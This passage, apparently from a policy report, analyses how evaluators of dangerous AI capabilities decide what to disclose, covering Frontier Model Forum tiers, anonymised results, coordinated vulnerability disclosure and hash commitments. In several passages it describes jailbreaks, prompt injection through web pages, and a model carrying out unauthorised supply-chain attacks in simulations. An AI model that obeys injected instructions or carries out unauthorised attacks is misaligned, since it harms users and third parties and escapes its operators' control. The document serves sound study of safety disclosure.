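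An independent scientist might question the 5%. With only 20 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 24%. The questions might be faulty, or depend on photographs that the evaluator didn't give the model. The developer's safety team would care more about the high scores, because the model is already reliable enough at stages A to C to need safeguards there.

An unskilled misuser would learn from the breakdown to look elsewhere for help with stage E. The breakdown would be even more useful to someone who can already do stage E, because that person needs only four right answers from the model and has about a 27% chance of getting them.

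The other source of help could be a second AI model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that tests of one model at a time can miss this danger, because adversaries could combine models with complementary strengths. Suppose another developer's model has the same scores in reverse, from 5% at stage A to 95% at stage E, so that it also averages 62%. A misuser who consulted the better model at each stage would have scores of 95%, 90%, 80%, 90% and 95%, and the chance of five right answers would be about 58%. Publishing both breakdowns would show a misuser which model to use at each stage, but a regulator would need access to both to notice the problem.

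One compromise is to publish the average and the lowest stage score without naming the stage. The public would learn that the model fails badly at something an attacker needs, which is the main fact missing from the 62%. The evaluator could give regulators the scores with the stages named. A specialist might still guess the stage, so this works best when the order of difficulty isn't obvious.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

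The most detailed industry guidance on these choices is the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations*, published on 18 March 2025. It covers only biology, and it sorts 18 kinds of information into material for the public, for trusted networks and for private disclosure. The table groups the 18 kinds by the part of the evaluation they come from.

| Part of the evaluation | Public | Trusted networks | Private |
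|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Research question and general field | Fully specified threat model | Most of the threat model, if the threat is very large |
| Methods | Type of test and its general content; full methods for public benchmarks | Detailed design, especially of new techniques | Details of some tests, such as uplift studies |
| Participants | Their expertise in biology and experience with the model | | |
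| Models | Names of the models tested | That some model can be exploited, without naming it or the method | How to exploit a specific model |
| Test items | One redacted example question; harmless example tasks | Some hazardous example tasks | Private test sets and some hazardous example tasks |
| Results | Accuracy, general risk level, human baseline, how scores were calculated; full results on public benchmarks | Detailed analysis and interpretation | |
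| Model enhancements | Possibly the effort spent or general principles | Further details | Some details |
| Training data | Possibly that the developer left out certain data | | Data used to raise biology scores |
| Limitations | Weaknesses in the methods and findings | | |

These are general recommendations, and the Forum says the tiers of eight of the 18 items may change depending on the test's results. Members also differ in what they publish. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that reports published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in spring 2025 each included useful details that the others lacked.

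The Forum wants every report on a benchmark, meaning a standard set of test questions, to include one example question. The evaluator should redact anything potentially hazardous, such as the specific virus. This is a modest request; McCaslin and colleagues also want a sample answer. Without the answer, a reader can tell what the question is about but not how demanding the marking is.

The Forum also wants evaluators to make clear that the example tasks they publish are low-risk. Using low-risk examples protects the public, but it could make a test look easier than it is, because the harmless questions may also be the simple ones. An evaluator could reduce this problem by stating how many experts answered the example correctly and how they scored on the whole test.

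The Forum thinks reports should name the models they evaluate so that other researchers can interpret and repeat the work, but should not draw attention to a model that is especially good at producing harmful information and has poor safeguards. If such a model is already public, the Forum would still name it. It accepts that this may increase the hazard, because outside security experts would also have a chance to deal with the problem.

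In the five-stage example, the overall accuracy of 62% is a public finding, but the tiers don't make clear where the scores for each stage belong. They could be part of that finding or part of the detailed analysis, which the Forum reserves for trusted networks. The Forum recommends wider sharing only with high confidence that no hazard will follow, so a cautious evaluator would publish only the average, even though it is the easiest number to misread.

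### The disagreement over model enhancements

In its footnotes, the Frontier Model Forum recorded a disagreement over whether to publish elicitation techniques, which it calls "model enhancements". Many experts argued for publishing them because other researchers need them to interpret and reproduce a score. The Forum worried that publishing them would help malicious users by drawing attention to dangerous capabilities. It did not find enough consensus for publication, so it put the techniques in the trusted-network tier.

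The Forum suggests that evaluators could publish an estimate of their effort, such as the number of hours, or general principles, such as whether the model could use tools. The hours would help readers spot a half-hearted test without giving malicious readers a method to copy. But somebody outside the company would still need the details to check that the evaluators spent the time well or to repeat the test.

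### Canada's guidance on different audiences

ISED's 2026 guidance sorts disclosure by audience rather than by type of information. The audiences are the public, trusted actors such as governments and independent oversight bodies, and the system's developers or owners. An evaluator can therefore describe the same finding in three ways. If the evaluator discovers a jailbreak, the developer may need the exact prompts to fix it. A government institute could receive the method through a secure channel. The public would get a description of the test that is too general for anyone to work out the prompts.

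The Forum would often reach a similar result, since its private tier also allows evaluators to tell developers and national security agencies about a vulnerability. The two differ more clearly on ordinary methods. ISED wants evaluators to explain exactly how they calculated a score, including the equation or code, the instructions to human graders, and the prompt and version of any AI model used for grading. It allows exceptions for safety, but the Forum keeps many in-depth methods within trusted networks from the start. ISED's approach is better for readers who want to check a result, but the Forum's list is more practical for an editor deciding whether to publish a particular paragraph, because it gives more specific answers.

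When a set of questions is too dangerous to release, ISED recommends publishing metadata about the questions and possibly synthetic examples, which are invented questions that resemble the real ones. The evaluator should also explain how the team created and validated the set. For the five-stage test, the metadata might include the number of questions per stage, the question writers' qualifications, the date of writing and how often two experts agreed on the correct answer. A synthetic example could ask about a failed procedure for a harmless organism.

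This gives a reviewer a fair idea of whether the team worked carefully, but it doesn't prove that the real questions measure what the team thinks they do. A synthetic question can also be safer than a redacted one, because it has no missing name for a specialist to recover, but the reader has even less reason to assume that it is typical. To check whether it is, someone without a stake in the result would have to compare it with the real questions.

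ISED proposes holding back part of a test even when the questions are harmless. The hidden part serves as a control. If a model does much better on the published questions than on similar hidden ones, it was probably trained on the published ones. ISED doesn't specify how much to hide, but suggests that the share has to be large to reduce contamination substantially. Otherwise, developers could use the published questions to generate similar ones and train their models on those.

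### Later guidance from the Forum

The dated list in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* runs to 31 July 2026 and includes no revision of the reporting tiers. The Forum did return to the subject that month in a brief. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) advises against relying on a single aggregate score. It recommends reporting results by language, dialect or script, type of harm and elicitation method, along with how much the graders disagreed.

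The reasoning is the same as in the five-stage example. Suppose a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests in nine languages but only 60% in a tenth. Its average refusal rate is about 94%, which looks reassuring. The developer could use a breakdown by language to see which one needs work, but a misuser could use it to choose which language to write in.

The Forum now wants more detailed reporting than a single average, but it does not state whether the public should see this breakdown. It recommends treating high-risk tests as private. It also lists common disclosure rules as work still to do, and these would make methods and aggregate results transparent while keeping sensitive questions private. The Forum also proposes datasheets, standard descriptions of a test that cover the threat model, the baseline for comparison, cultural assumptions and restrictions on handling.

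### A channel for the middle tier

On 28 March 2025, ten days after publishing its tiers, the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share safety information. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The agreement is voluntary and, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, covers information of three kinds:

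- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model
- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

A company that receives information may use it only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving evaluations, safeguards and threat detection. The Forum also set up legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors.

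The agreement does not match the middle tier exactly. The tiers would keep specific vulnerabilities out of trusted networks, but the members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks. This makes sense if a jailbreak for one company's model also works on another's, because the second company then needs to know about it. The three categories, however, do not mention detailed test methods. A company could share that its model helps with agent X as a capability of concern, but it is less clear that it would have to explain how it tested for this.

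Little is public about what the companies have shared. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop test datasets and guidance on how models should respond to prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses. In May the Forum reported that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but didn't describe them or give figures. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether members regularly exchange the evaluation details they leave out of public reports.

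The Forum's best-documented use concerns a different problem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, the three companies used it to share information about attempts to train rival models on the outputs of their models. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Such copying can produce a capable model without the original's safeguards, but it also costs the companies money, so their cooperation doesn't show that they would be equally open about an embarrassing test result.

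The agreement also leaves out most of the groups in the Forum's definition of a trusted network, which includes government agencies, outside researchers and key vendors. The Forum plans to try sharing with other AI companies first and is exploring arrangements with governments. Many developers already have separate voluntary channels to the US government. But in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told a congressional subcommittee that companies needed clearer guidance on when sensitive information they voluntarily give an agency could become public. Until they have that guidance, companies can't be sure that details they share in confidence will stay confidential.

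## When the result decides what is published

Evaluators may change how much detail they plan to publish about a test after seeing the result, a practice called results-dependent disclosure. For example, a report might include a model's scores for every stage of making agent X if it failed at most of them, but only a risk rating if the model did well.

### Which details depend on the result

The eight kinds of information that the Frontier Model Forum marks as results-dependent are:

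- the names of the models tested
- example tasks
- the method of analysis
- the main findings
- the full threat model
- the detailed interpretation of the results
- elicitation techniques
- specific vulnerabilities in a model.

In footnotes, the Forum adds that evaluators may want to hide the sub-field they tested, or describe the participants only in general terms, if the results would make those facts hazardous. But it wants evaluators to report results on public benchmarks in full, which is sensible because anyone with access to the model can run those benchmarks themselves.

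A result can make an ordinary detail hazardous, such as the names of the models tested. Naming them is harmless unless one turns out to give dangerous answers and have poor safeguards. Then someone who wants to misuse a model would know which one to choose.

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. When a model crosses one, the Forum accepts that researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful details private and publish only high-level information, such as the overall risk level.

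### Whether a claim of inability calls for more openness

According to the Forum, some experts want evaluators to be more open about every category when they claim that a model can't do something dangerous. Developers use such claims in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to release. The experts argue that there is less to hide because the evaluators have already checked that the dangerous capability is absent, and that outsiders need the details to judge whether the claim is true.

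When a model scores poorly, there is usually less to hide in what it wrote, since a transcript full of wrong answers about agent X is little use to an attacker. But the questions and grading rubric were written by human experts and are just as hazardous whatever the model scores. If a model gets 5% on stage E, the rubric still contains the correct answers to all 20 questions. A low score therefore supports publishing more of the scores and transcripts, but not more of the questions or rubric.

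It also assumes the evaluators were right. One good answer can show that a model has an ability, but even a hundred bad answers may mean only that the evaluators used poor prompts. If someone later finds a better way to use the model, its published near misses could show them where to start. A model below a threshold may also still be useful to an attacker. The model in the earlier example fails at stage E but answers 95% of the questions on stage A.

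The case for outside checking is stronger when a developer says its model lacks a dangerous capability. The developer may then release the model without extra safeguards, so a mistake would leave the public unprotected. The developer also benefits from being believed, because admitting to a dangerous capability usually brings extra costs, although a company may also like to advertise how powerful its model is. Outsiders would especially want to know how testers tried to elicit the capability, information the Forum by default keeps within trusted networks.

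Once a model crosses a threshold, the developer relies on its safeguards to keep the public safe. Outsiders then have less reason to question the capability tests and more need for information about how well the safeguards work.

A bigger difficulty is that the same report often contains both kinds of finding. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September 2026, Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons (a threshold it calls CB-1) but not novel ones (CB-2). The second judgment is based partly on Opus 5.5's failure to improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. The executive summary does not describe these weaknesses. Outsiders would need to know them to check the claim of inability, but a misuser could use the same list to learn which tasks require help from elsewhere. Evaluators can't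 disclose the evidence for the CB-2 finding while withholding the evidence for the CB-1 finding when both depend on the same tests.

### What readers can infer from silence

Deciding what to disclose based on the results can also reveal what the evaluator is trying to hide. If evaluators withhold details only for models that cross a threshold, a reader who knows this rule and finds no details can be certain that the model crossed it.

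Now suppose that evaluators also withhold details for half of the models that did not cross it. Out of 100 models, 20 cross the threshold and 80 do not. Details are missing for all 20 of the first group and 40 of the second, or 60 models altogether. Only 20 of those 60 crossed the threshold, so the chance that a model with missing details did so is one in three. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

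P(crossed | silence) = (0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.2 / 0.6 ≈ 33%

Evaluators can weaken the inference further by withholding details for more of the models below the threshold:

| Share of below-threshold models with details withheld | Reports without details, out of 100 | Chance that a model without details crossed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 100% |
| Half | 60 | 33% |
| Three-quarters | 80 | 25% |
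| All | 100 | 20% |

Readers learn nothing from missing details only when evaluators withhold them for every model, which leaves the reader's estimate at the original 20%. But evaluators then keep details about 80 models from the public to conceal the results of the other 20.

The calculation assumes that readers know the rule and that someone ran the test, but they often know neither. The missing basic facts that McCaslin and colleagues complained about also make a deliberate omission harder to spot. If developers reported more thoroughly, each remaining gap would be more revealing.

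The public often already knows that a model crossed a threshold. Fortune (2025), for example, reported OpenAI's "high" biological rating for ChatGPT agent the day after the company published it. But an omitted score can reveal which specific capability the evaluators found. Suppose a developer's last three reports gave scores for stages A to E, and its new report rates the model "high" but gives scores only for stages A to D. Readers will guess that the model has become good at stage E. The developer could avoid this by leaving out all five scores, but it would then also withhold four that are safe to publish.

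### Ways to make silence less revealing

An evaluator can decide what to publish before running the test. This prevents a company from seeing an embarrassing score and then deciding that the score is hazardous. Readers can still draw inferences from what the report leaves out, and they can do so more confidently if the rule is public and depends on the result.

To avoid that, the evaluator has to commit to the same level of detail for every result. But the Forum warns that safety research may unexpectedly find exploitable vulnerabilities, and an evaluator who had promised to publish full transcripts would not want to publish a working jailbreak. The rule therefore needs an exception for emergencies, and readers who see an evaluator use the exception will know that something unexpected happened.

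Withholding the same details for every model works like a government agency's reply that it can "neither confirm nor deny" having certain records. The agency has to give this reply even when it has no records, or people would learn to read it as a yes. Evaluators would also have to withhold stage scores for both weak and strong models.

This conflicts with the inability argument. If an evaluator publishes more about models that fall short, readers can learn something from its silence about the others. An evaluator can partly satisfy both aims by treating each kind of detail the same way for every model. For example, it could always publish the average score and the hours spent on elicitation, and always withhold hazardous questions and correct answers. Vetted outsiders could see the rest whatever the result, so they could check a claim of inability without the public learning anything from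 who was given access.

Evaluators can also publish detailed results without naming the models, so that readers learn what current models can do but not which one can do it.

### The UK institute's colour names

The UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, took this approach in its first technical results, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, published in May 2024. It tested five publicly available language models, which it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The models answered more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions, and most did about as well as human experts. Yellow gave incomplete answers more often than the experts did. Purple did better than the experts on some advanced questions that asked for new experimental ideas.

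Using colours in place of model names let the institute report frankly on safeguards. Green complied with up to 28% of the institute's private harmful questions even when no one tried to bypass its safeguards. When the institute used simple jailbreaks and made five attempts at each question, every model it reported on complied at least once with almost every question. The institute gave each developer the detailed findings for its own model, so the companies could fix problems that the public could not trace to them.

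The institute left Yellow out of the safeguard results without giving a specific reason. It said it had focused on the most capable models for some problems, but a reader can't tell whether that is why Yellow is missing. Because the institute had no earlier reports to compare with, readers could infer very little from the unexplained omission.

Anonymity made the results harder to use. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* noted that nobody knew which models the institute had tested or whether it had the latest versions. The BBC's technology editor wrote that she doubted the tests covered GPT-4o or Google's Project Astra. A company choosing a model could not identify Green in order to avoid it, and Green's developer faced no public pressure to improve it.

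The colours may not have hidden the models' identities very well either. The institute published each model's results on public hacking challenges and a public set of harmful requests, so a determined reader could run those tests and look for matching scores. Without those results, someone who had guessed the five models would still face 120 ways of matching them to the colours.

The AI Security Institute gave no results from an earlier test. Its chair wrote in the *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the institute had tested a frontier model before release and would share more about such testing "in due course". The institute was therefore willing to publish anonymous results for public models, but it withheld the results for a model that was not yet public.

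Until December 2025, the AI Security Institute shared its test results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. That month it published combined results from tests of more than 30 systems over two years in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute wanted to show general trends rather than compare particular models or developers, and it withheld the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Many of the report's charts show the best score achieved so far. The institute also reported finding vulnerabilities in every system it had tested, which does not single out any developer.

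The AI Security Institute now names models in at least some reports. On 28 September 2026 it published a post whose title names GPT-6 Astra as the model that carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other software depends on) in simulations. The institute found that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. Customers need the name to protect themselves, and it helps someone planning misuse less than the name of a model that readily answers questions about weapons. The post therefore doesn't show that the institute would now name a model like Green.

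### Whether to name a vulnerable model

The Forum's advice on this question is inconsistent. The Forum advises against drawing attention to vulnerable models, but would still name one that is already public so that outside experts can help. Later in the document, the Forum tells evaluators not to publish a model's name if the model has an exploitable vulnerability that could significantly increase biological risk, and makes no exception for public models.

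Naming every tested model without identifying the vulnerable one would be a poor way to follow both pieces of advice. Outside experts can't fix a problem they haven't been told about, and the omission would not hide much from misusers. If an evaluator lists five models and reports that one has poor safeguards, a misuser can try the same request on all five.

The Forum also puts too much weight on whether the model is public. Naming an unreleased model does little immediate harm because outsiders can't use it, and the developer has time to fix it. Once the model is public, naming it helps customers and researchers, but also people who want to misuse it.

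Whether anyone can fix the problem matters more. If a company runs a model on its own servers, the evaluator can tell the company first and the public after a fix. But if a developer has released the model's weights, the files needed to run it, people can keep copies that no update will reach. Outside experts have less chance of fixing those copies, and misusers could keep using the report to choose a model. The Forum's reason for naming public models is therefore weakest for models whose weights have been released.

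### After the leading models reached the thresholds

OpenAI first treated a product as High capability in biology and chemistry in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published four months after the Forum's tiers. It later gave the same rating to gpt-5-thinking and, in August 2026, to updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic also treats its leading models as having CB-1 capabilities, so crossing a biological threshold has become normal.

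If developers followed the Forum's advice for crossed thresholds literally, their reports on leading models would now give the public little more than a risk rating. Leaving out the details would reveal little about whether a model had crossed a threshold. If 95% of leading models cross it, a reader who sees no details can raise their estimate that a particular model crossed it only from 95% to 100%. But the public would lose most of the evidence about the models that matter most.

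A threshold is also an unreliable basis for deciding what to withhold. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It chose the High rating as a precaution, because its earlier models were already close to the threshold and each new one was slightly better. OpenAI neither claimed that the model lacked the capability nor found that it had it, and the Forum does not explain how open an evaluator should be in such a case. Developers can also change thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its safety policy. If crossing a threshold determined how much a company published, the company could change what it had to disclose by redefining the threshold.

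OpenAI did not retreat to a bare rating when it first used the High category. It still published results test by test:

- ChatGPT agent scored above 20% on questions about each of five stages of creating a biological threat.
- On 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, it did better than earlier models but worse than the median of 19 scientists with PhDs, who scored 42%.
- On ten very difficult biology questions chosen by SecureBio, it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3.

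OpenAI also reported that the model partly succeeded at a simulated task about obtaining a pathogen by evading an established control, but named neither the pathogen nor the control. It disclosed less about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other material that the model will read. It withheld the specific attacks to avoid giving future attackers "a roadmap". *Risky Business*, from the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), praised the system card for its detail.

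Anthropic's reports do not show an obvious retreat either. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the biological threshold it used at the time, and it reported ten kinds of test, including trials with human participants. That August it published Claude Opus 4.1's results on tests for the threshold it already treated as reached and for the next one. A year later, the system card for Mythos 5.1 still had a long section on such tests. Even in the executive summary for Opus 5.5, Anthropic goes beyond a rating by comparing the model with Mythos 5.1 and giving a general reason for ruling out CB-2. But the number of pages or tests is only a rough guide, because a long section can still omit what a reader needs to check its conclusions.

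The commentator thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, called OpenAI's system card for that model "stingy" after reading Anthropic's longer ones. He was comparing two companies, so his complaint does not show that OpenAI disclosed less because its models had crossed a threshold.

The High rating may have changed so little partly because OpenAI was already keeping the most hazardous material out of its reports. The ChatGPT agent system card describes the long biology questions and their detailed rubrics only in general terms. Those questions would be dangerous to publish even if the model had failed every one, so OpenAI did not need to see the score before deciding to withhold them.

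## Delaying publication until a fix or safeguard exists

Some details are dangerous only until someone fixes the underlying problem. An evaluator who finds a way around a model's safeguards, for example, can keep the method secret until the developer blocks it, and then publish a full account.

Evaluators can delay publication until a condition is met, such as the release of a software patch, a new safeguard or a medical treatment, or until a set date. The difference matters most when the fix never comes. A condition-based delay then never ends and the public never learns of the problem, while a time-based delay ends on schedule, even if publication helps attackers use an unfixed flaw.

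The Frontier Model Forum's rule for specific model vulnerabilities allows wider sharing after a fix or after a preset time, such as 12 months. But the Forum doesn't require wider sharing then, and it doesn't say whether "more widely" means with the public or with a larger group of trusted experts. Elsewhere in the same document, the Forum tells evaluators not to publish findings that point to an exploitable vulnerability "until fixed", with no time limit. An evaluator who found a vulnerability a year ago that is still unfixed could cite the Forum to justify either publishing it or withholding it.

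### How coordinated disclosure works in software

Both kinds of delay are familiar in computer security, where researchers follow a procedure called coordinated vulnerability disclosure:

1. A researcher finds a flaw and writes a report explaining how to reproduce it, often with a short program that triggers it.
2. The researcher sends the report privately to the vendor, meaning the company or volunteers who maintain the software.
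3. The vendor confirms the flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a patch.
4. The vendor releases the patch, and users install it.
5. The researcher publishes the technical details, so that others can check the fix and learn from the mistake.

Originally the vendor decided when the researcher could publish. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, explains that its researchers had worked this way for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and vendors never fixed some flaws. The team therefore started giving vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details. By July 2025 it had applied this deadline to 2,131 flaws. Vendors fixed 95.5% of them in time, counting a short grace period, and the team published the other 95 without a patch.

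From 2021, under its *90+30 policy*, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing a flaw's details if the vendor met the 90-day deadline, so that users could install the patch. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced the end of that rule on 13 November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), the team now publishes 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

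The table shows when the details could come out under each rule, counting from the day the researcher reports the flaw.

| Rule | Fix on day 20 | Fix on day 80 | No fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish only after a fix | Day 20 | Day 80 | Never |
| Frontier Model Forum, using its 12-month example | From day 20 | From day 80 | From about day 365 |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | Day 50 | Day 110 | Day 90 |
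| Project Zero's current rule | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Project Zero's rule from January 2028 | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 30 |

### Why software deadlines are getting shorter

Delaying publication protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw, and AI models have made attackers more likely to know. Silvanovich argued that attackers can now find the same flaws more quickly and can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that the company's reward programme for outside researchers received 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, which is some evidence that more people are finding the same flaws. The increase could partly reflect a larger number of reports overall, so it doesn't show how often attackers find a flaw that a researcher is keeping secret.

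Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws while they were still learning to work faster. They also worried about having to fix the flaws it found before more serious ones reported by others. A deadline speeds up a fix only if the vendor has people available to write it, and in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that software maintainers would eventually burn out and give up.

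### Applying the procedure to AI models

AI developers have borrowed this procedure for flaws in their models. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposed that developers tell each other about significant risks and how to reduce them, as software companies do. The comparison works fairly well for a jailbreak of a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because there is no need to wait another month for users to install a fix. Attackers also can't read the fix as they can read a software patch, although they can test whether the jailbreak still works.

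Publishing an unfixed jailbreak may be more dangerous than publishing an unfixed software flaw. Project Zero defended its disclosure deadlines partly by arguing that a typical report describes only one part of an attack, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably find another flaw. A jailbreak, by contrast, may be text that anyone can paste into a chatbot. It may also work on other companies' models, so the evaluator needs to know whether those companies have fixed it too.

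### The flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had to delay publishing much of its evidence about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it initially released only to selected partners. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, asked the model to find unknown flaws in real software. This avoided contamination, because the model couldn't have memorised flaws that nobody had discovered. But it also meant that the best evidence of the model's ability was a collection of ways to attack software that people were still using.

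When the team published its account on 7 April 2026, more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. The team described a few patched ones in detail, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, and others only in general terms. For example, one flaw was in a program that keeps customers' virtual machines separate on a shared server. The team described the type of error and admitted that the model had failed to build a working attack from it, but did not name the program.

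Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims difficult to verify. They did report one outside check, in which expert contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. But the team could fully describe only the flaws that vendors had patched quickly, which may not have been typical of the rest.

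The team also published 15 cryptographic hashes in an appendix, each a short string computed from a secret document about a flaw or a way to exploit one. The team promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days (90 plus 45) of reporting the flaw. For a flaw reported on the day of publication, the deadline would be 20 August 2026. But the appendix doesn't show when the team reported each flaw, so readers can't work out when each document is due.

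### How a hash commitment works

A hash function turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string. Carlini and colleagues used a public standard called SHA-3 in a version that produces 224 bits, which they wrote as 56 characters. An evaluator can use such a function to commit to a finding without revealing it:

1. Write a document describing the finding.
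2. Compute the document's hash and publish only the hash.
3. Publish the document when it is safe to do so.
4. Let readers compute the document's hash and compare it with the one published earlier.

The hash does not reveal the finding because there is no known practical way to recover the document from it. Trying documents at random would take about 2²²⁴ attempts. The evaluator also can't secretly replace the document later, because that would require two documents with the same hash. Finding such a pair would take about 2¹¹² attempts, or roughly 5 followed by 33 zeros, which is far beyond any existing computer.

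The hash proves very little until the evaluator publishes the document. In a footnote, Carlini and colleagues admit that the hashed files could be empty. Once they publish a matching document, readers can be confident that the team had it when it published the hash. Readers still have to test whether the flaw is real and serious, and the hash can't show whether the model found it without human help.

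A dishonest evaluator could also publish hashes of two contradictory predictions and later reveal only the one that came true. Readers can guard against this by asking the evaluator to account for every hash, including those whose documents it never releases. But they can't use a hash to force anyone to publish the document behind it.

An evaluator who hashes a document containing a test score needs to add a long random string to the document first. Otherwise, if the document reads "Stage A: 95%", someone who guesses the wording can compute the hashes for all 101 whole-number scores from 0% to 100% and see which one matches. A detailed report on a software flaw is usually too long and specific for anyone to guess.

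### Anthropic's ledger and its missed deadlines

Anthropic later used the same method for a public ledger of flaws its models found. On 2 November 2026, the ledger had 7,349 hashes. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, or about 12%. Under a rule of waiting for a fix, most of the reported flaws would still have been secret then.

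According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, readers at first see only a hash and a date. They learn how serious the flaw is after the company reports it, and which software it affects after the disclosure period ends. Anthropic keeps every hash on the ledger, but can mark an entry as withdrawn or duplicate without revealing the document. This is reasonable if two entries describe the same flaw, but readers have to trust Anthropic that they do. The dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. Proving when a hash appeared requires a copy of the page saved by someone outside the company.

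Outsiders soon used the ledger to check the deadlines. About three weeks after the ledger launched, Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, counted ten findings past the company's 90-day deadline but still secret. Another 168 would reach the deadline within a month. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but anyone could repeat the count. He also pointed out that Anthropic's policy called both for sharing details as soon as a patch came out and for waiting 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details.

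On 16 November 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it still hadn't published some serious findings that were past the 90-day deadline, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) doesn't explain why the company missed the deadline or give the number of late findings. The post also shortens the deadline for flaws reported from January 2027 to 30 days for serious ones and 45 days for others.

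Anthropic's full policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, still has both rules that Garrity found contradictory, though the wait after a patch is now 30 days. The rules are compatible if the company means to publish a summary as soon as a patch exists and the full details a month later, but it should say so. Anthropic also reserves the right to change a deadline in extenuating circumstances. It promises to communicate any change and the reason "as appropriate", which leaves it free to decide how much to explain. Project Zero has published a list of the ten cases, out of about 2,100, in which it extended a deadline.

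### A toxin that already had an antitoxin

The 2013 botulinum case, which Lewis and colleagues discussed, shows how withholding details until a fix exists can delay the fix. Researchers at California's public health department had found a botulinum toxin that seemed to resist existing antitoxins in an infant with botulism. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published their work that October without the toxin's gene sequence, which the researchers planned to withhold until there was a treatment.

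In late 2014 researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration published the genome of the bacterium, including the toxin gene. The toxin was a hybrid of two known types. In 2015 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that an existing antitoxin neutralised it, which meant that a treatment had been available from the beginning.

The decision to withhold the sequence was easier to defend in 2013, when the researchers believed no treatment existed. If they had been right, publishing it could have helped someone make a weapon whose effects doctors could not treat. The mistake was to make publication depend on an untested claim while limiting who could test it. They could have kept the sequence out of the journal and still sent the strain promptly to several qualified laboratories.

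Evaluators could make a mistake by telling only the developer about a jailbreak, because outside researchers might find a better defence or show that the original result was wrong. Anthropic faced a similar complaint after it required partners to keep confidential the software flaws they found with Mythos (Computing, *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*). Critics argued that this could leave smaller organisations exposed to attacks. Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic now lets partners share findings if they follow responsible disclosure practices.

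### When no one can issue a patch

Anthropic gives vendors less time to fix more serious software flaws, so that they fix those first. But an evaluator with a more serious biological finding has reason to withhold it for longer, because no vendor can patch a correct answer about making a biological agent, and threatening to publish the answer won't make a vaccine arrive sooner.

An evaluator could delay publication until a defence exists outside the model, such as an effective treatment or better screening of DNA orders. But it may cover only part of the danger. A new antitoxin does not help if hospitals can't get enough of it, and better screening does not stop someone who already has the organism. The evaluator would need to specify which defence would make publication safe and how widely available it must be.

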